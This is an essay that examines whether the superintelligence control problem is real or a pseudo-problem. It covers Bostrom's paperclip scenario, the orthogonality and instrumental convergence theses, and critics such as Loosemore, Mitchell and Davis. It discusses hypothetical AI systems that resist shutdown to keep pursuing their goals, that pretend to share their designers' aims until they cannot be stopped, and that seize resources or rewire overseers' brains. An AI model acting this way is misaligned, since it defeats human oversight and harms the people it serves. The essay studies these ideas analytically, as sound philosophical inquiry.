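# Is the Control Problem for Superintelligence a Real Problem or a Pseudo-Problem?

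## What the control problem is and what would make it a pseudo-problem

The control problem is the question of how people could control a machine far more intelligent than they are. The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing the goals of a very intelligent machine, so its highest goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. It does this because its makers gave it a goal they didn't intend, not because it malfunctions or bears anyone ill will.

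Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky think the story points to a real difficulty. Others suspect that defining "superintelligence", "goal" and "understand" clearly would make the difficulty disappear. In the subtitle of *Superinteligence a problém kontroly*, a 2021 article in the Czech journal *Filosofie dnes*, Jaroslav Malík asks whether the control problem is a real problem or a pseudo-problem. Answering him requires some definitions, because several of the words have technical senses narrower than their everyday ones.

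Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than even the most gifted people at almost everything, and he explicitly counts wisdom and social skills as well as creativity in science. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it is good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community don't qualify either, because they are too loosely knit to count as single intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives almost the same definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The inclusion of social skills is important because much of the dispute is about whether a machine that had them could still get an instruction wrong.

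Most of this literature takes its definition of intelligence from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected more than seventy existing definitions before proposing their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus. The "wide range" requirement excludes Deep Blue, which only played chess. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), all that matters is good performance across many environments, whatever goes on inside the agent. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the word similarly, for skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A machine can be intelligent in this sense whether or not its goals are sensible. Someone who thinks real intelligence includes judgement about what is worth doing will reject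 parts of the argument for that reason alone, and some of that disagreement is about what "intelligence" means.

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with a final goal. For the paperclip machine, paperclips are final, while steel, electricity and staying switched on are instrumental. Bostrom uses this distinction in two theses. His orthogonality thesis, which has its critics, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek some of the same means. One is survival. A machine that still exists tomorrow can keep working towards its goal, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if it doesn't value its existence for its own sake.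 Bostrom reasons in the same way about keeping one's final goal unchanged, and he also includes better technology, better cognition and more resources among these shared means.

Bostrom's 2014 book defines the control problem as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a narrow sense, how humans can stay in control of a superintelligent system, from a wide sense, how they can ensure that such a system turns out well by human standards. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on the legal status of AI, reserves "control" for the question of whether humans could contain or deactivate the system and calls the question about its goals "alignment". Bostrom's phrase covers both questions. He considers limiting what a superintelligence can do as well as shaping its goals, but he puts little trust in the limits.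 A machine without internet access or robot arms might still talk a human guard into letting it out, or send radio signals by shuffling the electrons in its circuits. Most of the problem, and most of the criticism of it, therefore concerns the machine's goals.

### Intended, specified and acquired goals

People use the phrase "the machine's goal" for three different things. The intended goal is what the designers want the system to pursue. The specified goal is what they write down, or what they reward in training. The acquired goal is what the finished system pursues. In the paperclip case, the designer wants a good supply of paperclips, made from metal, without anyone getting hurt, but the instruction is only to make "as many as you can". Malík remarks that it never occurs to the designer that anyone could take the instruction differently.

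How these goals can come apart depends on how a machine gets its goal in the first place. Between 2003 and 2014 the usual assumption was that programmers would write it in as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. The machine then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*), summed over all outcomes *s*

Here P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if the machine does *a*, and U(*s*) is the number the function assigns to that outcome. Suppose U counts only paperclips. If one plan is certain to yield 1,000,000 paperclips and harms nobody, and another is certain to yield 1,000,001 but flattens a town, the machine chooses the second, because it scores one point higher and U does not count the damage to the town. More intelligence would give the machine better estimates of P and more actions to choose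 from, but it would not change U.

On this picture, the acquired goal is the specified goal, programming errors aside, and the problem is that what the designers specified can differ from what they intended. Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which the machine fulfils the specified goal in a way that violates the designers' intention. In one of his examples, a machine given the goal "make us smile" paralyses human facial muscles into permanent smiles. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* compares the difficulty to that of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

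Developers of current AI systems mostly train neural networks instead of writing utility functions of this kind. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. The network produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people's judgements about which outputs are better. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) gives helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the usual targets, and notes how much human feedback this training takes.

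Training creates a second gap. The scores favour certain behaviour, but more than one goal could produce that behaviour during training. So a system might acquire a goal that differs from the specified one, even if the designers specified exactly what they intended. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the possibility that a system develops hidden subgoals that deviate from its top-level objective, even when that objective is sound.

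An old story about a neural network illustrates the problem. Its makers trained it to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs of woodland. It did well in their tests but no better than chance when the army tried it. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Malík retells this from Yudkowsky and warns that it may be a legend, since Yudkowsky could not trace a primary source. The story is therefore very weak evidence, but it shows how training photographs can fit both the rule the makers wanted and the rule the network learned.

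This difference affects both sides of the argument. An objection to the idea of a program that follows its instructions literally may not apply to trained systems. An argument for danger that relies on a single explicit utility function doesn't automatically apply to them either, because someone has to show that they behave as if they had one.

### The argument in eight premises

Malík reconstructs the case for the control problem as a formal argument, which makes it easier to see what a critic has to deny. In paraphrase:

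1. AI will exist.
2. If AI exists, superintelligence will arise.
3. Because a superintelligence is an AI, it will have one final goal.
4. An intellect of any level can have any final goal.
5. A superintelligence may interpret its final goal differently from the way we intended.
6. Certain convergent instrumental values follow from having a final goal.
7. Those values need not work in our favour.
8. If a superintelligence misinterprets its final goal, or acquires values that harm us, we lose control of it.

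Conclusion: with the arrival of superintelligence, we necessarily face the control problem.

Malík uses "AI" to mean human-level intelligence, so the existence of today's systems does not by itself settle premise 1. Premise 2 rests on an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at all such tasks would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and intelligence would climb far beyond the human level. Malík lists several ways this could stall. For instance, intelligence may have a ceiling, or each step may bring a smaller gain than the one before. If the first gain were 10 per cent and each later gain were half the previous one, the total gain would never be much more than 21 per cent.

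It still makes sense to grant premises 1 and 2 for the sake of argument, because whether superintelligence will exist is a separate question from whether the worry about it makes sense. If nobody ever builds one, the control problem will never have arisen in practice, but that wouldn't show it was confused. A plan for evacuating a city in a flood is intelligible even if the city never floods. The charge that the problem is confused is interesting only if we suppose that superintelligence does arrive. Malík proceeds in much the same way. He thinks refuting premise 1 would be the strongest way to defeat the argument, but he leaves it aside because many others have already tried and because he sees further obstacles even if AI does arrive. He regards superintelligence as possible and declines to predict a date.

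The two premises do not specify what kind of superintelligence will arrive. Bostrom notes that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit some human motives, and Malík thinks the control problem would then apply to a lesser degree. The remaining premises apply best to a machine that is unlike humans.

Whether the argument is valid depends on what "facing the control problem" means. Premises 5 and 7 are about what may happen, while the conclusion is about what must happen. If the phrase meant losing control, the conclusion would not follow. It seems fairer to read it as facing a danger that somebody has to avert, and a real possibility of losing control is enough for that.

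Premise 8 joins two separate routes to disaster with an "or": misinterpretation (premise 5) and convergent instrumental values (premises 6 and 7). The second route requires no misunderstanding. As Malík acknowledges when he introduces the argument, a superintelligence with a quite harmless final goal could still come into conflict with us over resources or its own survival. A critic who shows that a superintelligence would always understand what we meant has therefore ruled out only the first route.

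Malík's reconstruction may also not fully match the argument it targets. An argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lays out the reasoning of the 2014 book differently. On the map, the case for catastrophe combines the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis with the claim that an early superintelligence would have the means to bring the Earth's resources under its control. The control problem is then how to prevent this. The map has no premise about a single final goal and none about interpretation. These are premises 3 and 5 in Malík's version, the two he attacks hardest, and refuting them would not automatically refute the argument on the map. Malík's list, in turn, leaves the claim about power implicit in premise 8. His version does have support in the texts. Bostrom wrote of a "top goal" in 2003, and Luke Muehlhauser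 and Louie Helm, whom Malík quotes, describe a superintelligence that recognises only precisely specified rules and values.

### Four verdicts

A question is a pseudo-problem if it disappears once its terms are clear. "What lies north of the North Pole?" is an example, since anyone who knows what "north" means stops asking. People who dismiss the control problem do not always mean that it is a pseudo-problem in this sense, and four different verdicts on it are easy to confuse.

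The first way the control problem could be a pseudo-problem is if the worry behind it is incoherent. Malík's central charge is that a machine cannot be both a general intelligence that outdoes us at everything and a mind so alien that it misreads what we say. If he is right, a superintelligent paperclip machine is a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor, and the control problem, as its proponents state it, is a pseudo-problem in the strict sense.

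Another view is that the worry is coherent enough but misdescribes some other problem. Wolfhart Totschnig states this view in the title of a 2019 article, "The Problem of Superintelligence: Political, Not Technological". For example, a village that asks how to appease the river spirit has a flood problem, which will remain even if the villagers stop believing in the spirit. The original question is then a pseudo-problem only in a weaker sense, because a real problem replaces it. Malík also takes this view. He concludes that the control problem conflates two problems, one about operating tools and one about dealing with persons, and he considers both as serious as the original. He explicitly says that a superintelligence could still be dangerous.

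*Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Nicholas Agar, 2016) treats the worry as coherent but improbable. Agar accepts that people could probably do little about a superintelligence that formed the goal of exterminating humanity, but he denies that progress in AI is likely to produce one. He expects machines to become capable agents gradually, with early versions clumsy enough for their makers to notice and correct bad goals. He compares the control problem to building a longer-lasting car battery, a problem that is unsolved but that existing trends give reason to expect will be solved. He contrasts it with fetching a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the Cretaceous, where no such trend exists. His argument is a forecast about how the technology will develop, which could be wrong, and it presupposes that the control problem makes sense.

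Finally, the problem may be real but insoluble. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) argues that any sufficiently advanced AI will explore behaviour outside predictable limits, which makes perfect alignment unattainable, and recommends a population of competing AIs with partly overlapping goals instead. An insoluble problem can still be clear. Mathematicians could prove that squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible only because they knew exactly what the task was. In practice, calling the control problem insoluble is nearly the opposite of dismissing it. Agar, who thinks that Bostrom makes the problem look insoluble, observes that the only effective response would then seem to be to abandon AI altogether.

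Different evidence bears on each verdict. The record of how developers catch and correct faults in their systems matters a good deal for Agar's forecast, but much less for the claim that the problem is really political. A charge of incoherence needs a conceptual argument rather than an estimate of probabilities. It is also the easiest of the four verdicts to refute by example, because a single real system that combined the supposedly incompatible properties would show that they are compatible.

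## How a system could understand what was meant and not pursue it

Malík's fifth premise is that a superintelligence may interpret its final goal differently from the way we intended. The word "interpret" suggests a machine that misunderstands an instruction, and critics mostly attack that version. Bostrom defends a different one. In his 2014 book, he imagines programmers who manage to give a machine the final goal "make us happy". The machine implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might achieve the goal more efficiently by copying people's minds into computers, recording one minute of ecstasy and replaying it for ever on fast hardware. If the copies count as "us", this produces far more happiness than electrodes could.

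Bostrom largely accepts the objection that a superintelligent machine must know nobody wanted this. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he writes. But its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind. It would care about what they meant only as a means to its goal, for instance so that it could pretend to share their aims until they could no longer stop it. Perverse instantiation, as Bostrom describes it, therefore doesn't require the machine to misunderstand anyone when it acts.

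### Literalness and indifference

Other writers on Bostrom's side do make it sound like a misunderstanding. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm asked readers to imagine a "Golem Genie", a very powerful being that follows instructions precisely. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, one of their fiercest critics, quotes the two properties they expect to cause trouble. The first is superpower, the ability to reach goals by methods nobody expects. The second is "literalness", meaning that the genie recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, so it acts against what feels to people like common sense.

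"Recognises" can mean two things here. A tourist who doesn't recognise an idiom fails to understand it, while a court that doesn't recognise a foreign marriage knows the couple had a wedding but gives it no legal weight. If the genie is like the tourist, it can't grasp what we mean beyond the exact words, and "literalness" is a good name for its condition. If it is like the court, it understands what we mean but isn't motivated by it, and "indifference" is a better name.

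The two claims predict different behaviour. If asked what its designers wanted, a literal machine will answer incorrectly and an indifferent machine will answer correctly. Explaining the intention more carefully should improve the literal machine's behaviour but not the indifferent machine's, because the indifferent machine already understood it.

Yudkowsky's best-known example, from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), involves neither condition. In it, an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Your mother is inside a burning building and you can't reach her. The device doesn't accept English, so you show it her photograph and set it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, far enough from the centre that a reset is very unlikely. Pressing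 the pump's Emergency Regret Button would almost certainly cause a reset, but a burning beam falls on you before you reach it.

You could forbid explosions, but then she could fall out of a second-storey window and break her neck. Each added rule still allows other bad outcomes, because you care about her life, her health and her state of mind, and to a lesser extent about the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish "smaller than an entire human morality" is safe.

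The pump has no mind, so it cannot misunderstand or ignore you. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people citing the essay as a claim that AIs would fail to understand human values. He says the essay is about how much information those values contain, which affects how much someone has to get into a machine's goals. The story is a good argument that goals are hard to specify, but it is not evidence that an intelligent machine would fail to understand what people mean.

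### Three plans for making paperclips

A small calculation shows why a machine could understand what its designers meant and not be motivated to pursue it. Suppose the machine has three plans. The right-hand column gives the value of each outcome by the designers' own standards.

| Plan | Paperclips | Intended value |
|---|---|---|
| Run the factory normally | 1,000 | 10 |
| Run the factory day and night | 5,000 | 8 |
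| Turn the Earth into paperclip factories | 1,000,000,000,000 | −1,000,000 |

A machine that scores plans by the number of paperclips picks the third plan. If it also had a perfect model of what the designers want, it could fill in the right-hand column correctly itself, but it would still pick the third plan because that column doesn't enter its score. If it instead scored plans by its estimate of the intended value, and that estimate were accurate, it would pick the first plan.

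A literal machine, by contrast, would score plans by intended value but estimate that value badly. It would take "as many as you can" at face value and judge the third plan to be worth plus a million. It would therefore pick the same plan as the paperclip counter, and their behaviour would look the same from the outside. However, more intelligence would correct the literal machine's estimate and so change its choice, while it would only make the paperclip counter better at carrying out the third plan.

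Giving the designers' values some weight in the score helps little unless the weight is very large. If the score is the number of paperclips plus *w* times the intended value, then with *w* = 1,000 the first two plans score 11,000 and 13,000, while the third still scores 999 billion. The weight has to reach almost a million before the machine chooses the first plan. When one term in a score can grow without limit, it outweighs a moderate concern for everything else.

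The paperclip counter's knowledge of its designers can still affect what it does. If it expects them to discover the third plan and switch the machine off before it makes any paperclips, that plan scores zero and the second plan scores highest. The machine then behaves tolerably, but only as long as the designers can stop it.

This shows that there is no contradiction in a machine knowing our intentions accurately and having no concern for them. It doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine, or that a trained neural network contains anything like a single score.

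### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Loosemore thinks this whole class of scenarios is self-contradictory. The "maverick nanny" of his title is a machine told to maximise human happiness that puts everybody on a dopamine drip, whether they like it or not. He starts by arguing that such a machine, if it really were superintelligent, would have to know that its abstract concepts apply only loosely to the world and that new information can overturn what it now takes to be true. It would also know that its probabilities contain errors, that updates to its reasoning engine can have unexpected effects, and that limited resources force it to cut its searches short.

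The programmers now tell the nanny that the dopamine plan results from a design error. Their protest, along with everything people have written about happiness, is strong evidence that its reasoning is wrong. A coherent reasoner would take that evidence seriously, but the nanny carries on. Loosemore thinks this makes sense only if its builders have hard-wired what he calls a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the machine never reopens a conclusion. The nanny would then know that it is fallible but act as though it were not. Loosemore says he is asking only for consistency, and does not expect a machine to think like a person or share human morals.

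He has also argued that a machine that could overlook such a glaring inconsistency would probably have made similar blunders throughout its development. He sees no reason to expect it to fail this one test so badly and then outwit everyone who tries to unplug it.

The standard reply is that the nanny needn't have any false beliefs. It believes, correctly, that the drip will produce happiness as its goal defines happiness. It doesn't believe that people want the drip. It can even agree with the programmers that they made a mistake when they wrote the goal, but that gives it a reason to drop the plan only if its goal gives weight to what they intended. The paperclip counter can likewise doubt every figure in the table, revise its estimates daily and accept every correction the designers offer to the right-hand column. It will still choose the third plan as long as it expects that plan to produce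 the most paperclips, and it doesn't have to think itself infallible to do so. Loosemore treats the goal as a conclusion the machine has reached, but a final goal isn't a conclusion, and evidence can't refute it the way it can refute a belief.

The reply also answers most of the argument from competence. A wrong belief about electricity loses the machine paperclips, so it has a reason to correct the belief, but disregarding its designers' intentions loses it nothing if they can't stop it. We therefore wouldn't expect it to be equally careless about both. Loosemore's argument keeps some force while the machine is still weak, because disregarding its designers would then hinder its goal and they would have a chance to notice. This is close to what Agar expects to happen.

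Loosemore gives a further reason to think that self-improving machines, such as I. J. Good's runaway machines, would be safe. He predicts that a badly designed machine would detect the contradiction inside it and rewrite itself to remove the danger. If there is no contradiction, he has no basis for this prediction. A machine built to maximize paperclips would expect to make fewer of them if it rewrote itself to respect its designers' intentions, so it would have reason not to.

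Loosemore makes a stronger argument about checking. He proposes separate code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called something like this an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult the programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before consulting them. His objection seems right, because a ban on acting without approval isn't a quantity to maximise, and efficiency overrides it only if the designer allows that. Even so, somebody has to define "approval" so that it excludes approval the machine obtained with drugs, threats or lies. The Regret Button on the Outcome Pump fails for a similar reason, because it registers only a press and a dead user can't press it.

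His other strong point is about design. He thinks the dangerous machines all belong to one family, in which explicit logical statements represent the world and a utility function ranks its possible states. He contrasts this with "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another under weak constraints and no single line of code contains the goal. In 2014 he counted zero working general intelligences of the logical type and about seven billion people as examples of the other. Current language models are neural networks, so in this respect they look more like his second family. That is a good reason not to assume that the next machine will resemble the paperclip counter. But it is a claim about which machines people will build, whereas his main charge was that the dangerous ones are incoherent. The second family also doesn't seem especially safe, since many people know exactly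 what others want from them and do something else.

### Common sense and morality

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects more briefly to what she calls the fallacy of "dumb superintelligence", a phrase Loosemore has also used. One of her examples is a machine that is told to fix the climate and decides to eliminate all humans because they emit carbon dioxide. She finds it implausible that a machine could be clever enough to do this but lack the common sense to see that it defeats the purpose of the request.

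This is a strong objection to the idea that a superintelligence would take its instructions too literally. A machine that can outmanoeuvre billions of people has to predict what they will do, and it can hardly do that without knowing what they want. But to show that the machine wouldn't be indifferent to what people want, the objection needs the further premise that having common sense about people's wants includes being moved by them. The climate machine could explain very well why nobody would welcome its plan and still pursue it. Mitchell does doubt that intelligence can be separated so cleanly from human motives, but that doubt challenges the orthogonality thesis, and pointing out that a superintelligence wouldn't be stupid doesn't settle whether the thesis is true.

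Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, comes closer to supplying the missing premise in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. He finds it odd that Bostrom thinks intelligence is fairly easy to achieve and ethics very hard. Bostrom supports his view partly by pointing out how hard it is to program computer vision, but Davis replies that vision is itself a central problem of AI, and one Bostrom assumes somebody will solve. Davis thinks that understanding ethics as people now understand it is one of the easier problems in the field. He also thinks a superintelligence would need that understanding for its own purposes, since Bostrom credits it with great powers of social manipulation, and a manipulator who seems completely amoral is at a serious disadvantage. He sees no obvious technical obstacle to making a machine act on that understanding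 once it has it.

Davis proposes that the designers choose a collection of admirable people who are now dead and have the machine learn about them from their biographies. The designers then instruct the machine not to do anything that most of these people would have seriously disapproved of. The people have to be dead because the machine might otherwise manipulate their preferences. Davis means this only as a minimum standard, enough to rule out exterminating or enslaving us, and he concedes that it is impossible until an AI has very powerful understanding.

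Davis is probably right that an understanding of morality would come with the rest of the machine's intelligence. But his own example suggests why following morality is a separate matter. A confidence trickster needs a fine sense of what the victim considers decent, and uses it to take the victim's money. For the machine to obey the morality it understands, somebody has to connect its model of morality to whatever selects its actions. Davis's standard is one proposal for doing this, and not an obviously bad one. But it works only if the machine already acts on instructions as people mean them, and the dispute is over how to bring that about.

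### When the error happens

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the objection from stupidity in an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He imagines summoning a superintelligence, wishing for his values to be fulfilled and ending up in a heap of ashes. This could happen if the genie were clever and strong and bore him no grudge, but didn't care what the wish was supposed to mean. The argument that it couldn't happen overlooks this possibility. It holds that a genie too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it would not be a superintelligence, and that a genie would hate him only if somebody had built it to, which nobody did.

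Bensinger's title can mislead, because his genie does pursue the goal its programmers gave it. It follows that goal too faithfully, without caring what they intended when they wrote it.

His main argument is about timing. He distinguishes the "seed", a fairly simple program that people write, from the superintelligence that the seed later turns itself into. The superintelligence understands human values well, perhaps better than we do, but its goal comes from the seed, which people wrote without a superintelligence to help them. Instructing the seed to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to work them out doesn't remove the difficulty, because people have to write that instruction, including the criteria for which values are right, before the machine can understand what they mean. If the criteria are slightly off, the superintelligence adopts the wrong values, and later understanding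 what the programmers meant gives it no reason to change them.

Bensinger's argument helps show that an error can enter at several stages. One is specification, when the designers write down the wrong thing, as with the Outcome Pump. Bostrom also dwells on this stage in his book. He points out that programming languages have no built-in term for "happiness", so the programmer has to define the word, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

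An error can also enter during learning. Yudkowsky described a network that learns to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, inside a machine whose goal is to produce whatever the network classifies as a smile. Even a million training photographs might not include a microscopic picture of a smiley face, so the network could well classify one as a smile. A powerful enough machine would then cover the galaxy with them. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticising, replied that Yudkowsky had imagined a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley from a human face. Loosemore, who reports the exchange, finds this reply quite reasonable. It is reasonable if the machine has only one concept of a smile, but the machine could have two, a crude one that determines its score and a better one that it acquires later and uses for dealing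 with people. The better concept need not replace the crude one. One might fairly call the original training error a misunderstanding, but it occurred long before the machine became clever.

The remaining possibility is an error in action, in which the machine has the goal its designers intended but is wrong about what would achieve it. More intelligence helps prevent this kind of error, and the objections of Mitchell, Davis and Hibbard are strongest here. Malík's premise about misinterpretation describes an error in action if it is read as a claim about a finished superintelligence, so these critics have a good case against it as he words it. They have little case against Bensinger, who thinks the error occurs earlier.

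### The dispute over what Bostrom and Yudkowsky claimed

Around 2023, language models began to look like a test of this. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, generally did what its users meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Some people thought this refuted Yudkowsky. MIRI replied that nobody there had ever doubted that an AI could understand human values, and that the difficulty had always been making it care about them.

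In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that this reply leaves something out. He agrees that MIRI's researchers never expected an AI to lack understanding of human values. But he says they also expected difficulty with what they called value identification, which means producing an explicit function that people can consult and that sorts good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. This takes more than understanding, because a machine that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett argues that GPT-4 came close to providing such a function, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He concludes that value identification turned out to be easier than MIRI expected and that its researchers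 should say so.

Barnett has some good evidence about what people at MIRI expected. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares retold the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny would be only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Barnett also quotes Bensinger admitting that he and Yudkowsky did not predict such good language abilities so early.

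Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that he had not thought, at any time since 1996, that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. In his account the complexity of human values matters one step later. Getting anything at all into a machine's preferences is difficult and unreliable, and it is more difficult and more dangerous when the thing is intricate than when it is a single bit of information. MIRI's own research agenda of 2017, which Barnett quotes in a footnote, supports him on the main point. Its authors write that it isn't enough to build a system clever enough to figure out the intended goals. They compare it to people who learn that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction and who see no reason to give up contraception. (The comparison has limits, since natural selection has no intentions to disregard.)

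Both sides seem to be right about the history, because they are answering different questions. Yudkowsky and Bostrom distinguished understanding from caring well before language models entered the debate. But they also expected that people would have to spell out human values without much help from machines, which has held up poorly.

The commenters then argued over whether the new function is useful. A short program can now ask a language model what is good. One sceptic replied that a short program can also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers, and nobody would call that progress on the control problem. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger is slow, doesn't know the context and can't advise on every decision, whereas a language model built into the system has none of these limitations.

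The debate resumed in November 2025 over a sentence in John David Pressman's essay *Varieties of Doom*. Pressman wrote that, contrary to Bostrom's 2014 book, AIs will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they are superintelligent. As proof, he cited the passage in which Bostrom grants that the AI may understand us. Readers were baffled because Bostrom appeared to say the opposite of what Pressman attributed to him.

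A long exchange showed that Pressman was also talking about timing. Bostrom's superintelligence comes to understand happiness only after its goal is set, so its programmers must first define happiness in code. Pressman agrees that in 2014 nobody could see how to do that, even in principle. Today developers can start from a network that already has a rich concept of happiness and use it to set the goal. Pressman rewrote his sentence to make this clear.

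Some of his readers still disliked the word "misunderstand" for what goes wrong in training. They argued that we don't usually say a computer has misunderstood a programmer who makes a typing error, and that an untrained network has no mind with which to misunderstand anything. One participant replied that in practice developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text and only then shape its behaviour, by which point it already has a good deal of understanding.

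That order of events is the most important thing language models change. Bensinger's seed had to receive its goal before it could follow an English sentence, and he suspected that teaching it to understand "be friendly" would be at least as hard as programming friendliness directly. Neither assumption fits current systems well, and neither does the broom. Looking back a year later, Barnett observed that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intends, so they act on what was meant as well as understand it.

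These systems may understand what their designers meant without that meaning controlling what they do. Another participant in the 2025 exchange noted that early understanding contradicts Bostrom only if developers can train the early system to act on it. Pressman doesn't think this happens by default. He expects bad results if anyone naively trains a system to score well with a language model as the judge, but he says the problem has gone from practically impossible to "merely tricky". One commenter on Barnett's essay granted that current models care about our preferences, but doubted whether they would still care under much stronger optimisation or in situations their training never covered.

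GPT-4's good behaviour in 2023 is only modest evidence on that point. Most of what people asked of it resembled the first two rows of the paperclip table, where a misplaced goal does little harm, and its developers could change it or switch it off at any time. A paperclip counter would also have behaved well, and stayed in the factory, if it expected its designers to stop the third plan.

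## Whether high intelligence would rule out harmful goals

A highly intelligent machine could know what its designers meant and still make paperclips only if high intelligence doesn't guarantee better goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence at nearly every level "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". The name comes from a graph with intelligence and final goals on perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes, where nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. One such agent is a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on one island.

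The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, or the processing power to connect them to its decisions. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, and no agent could function if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material. He sets such goals aside and defends the thesis for the rest. None of these exceptions rules out the paperclip machine, because its goal is short and doesn't refer to intelligence.

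Bostrom explains in a footnote that "in principle" means the combinations are logically possible, not that they would be easy to build. The thesis is also not a prediction that superintelligences will be hostile, since the same graph includes ones with admirable goals.

### Believing and wanting

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have rejected the obvious objection that an agent intelligent enough to work out what is good would therefore act well. He thought that action takes a desire as well as a belief. Believing that there is water in the kitchen sends you there only if you're thirsty. If moral beliefs work the same way, a machine with no desire to avoid doing wrong could believe that killing people is wrong and still kill them.

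Hume's view is controversial, so Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong. First, moral beliefs might have some power to motivate, but a strong enough standing desire could override them. Second, a system might be highly intelligent without having any beliefs that motivate by themselves. Third, someone might build a powerful problem-solver so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire, and still be able to give it any goal.

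The first of these seems the easiest to accept, since people often act against their moral beliefs. The suggestion that the machine might lack the relevant beliefs fits poorly with Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, since it would presumably outdo us in moral philosophy too. The alien problem-solver is hard to assess without an example.

Bostrom also has to deal with philosophers who think that some goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference", who cares about his pains and pleasures much as anyone does, except for those that will come on a future Tuesday. The man has no false beliefs about Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday, although he will mind the agony in the normal way once Tuesday arrives.

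Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly what philosophers call instrumental rationality, and he points out that the man could still be highly intelligent in that sense. He might run a business brilliantly and schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays. If full rationality also requires sensible ends, a superintelligent paperclip maker may not be fully rational, but it would be no less able to carry out its plans.

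### The charge of equivocation

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that this narrow sense of intelligence causes trouble elsewhere in the argument. They reduce the case for danger to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but only because they read "intelligence" differently in each. The premise about control is plausible if it concerns general intelligence, meaning an ability like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if it concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal without questioning the goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid. (Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that no feathers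 are dark.)

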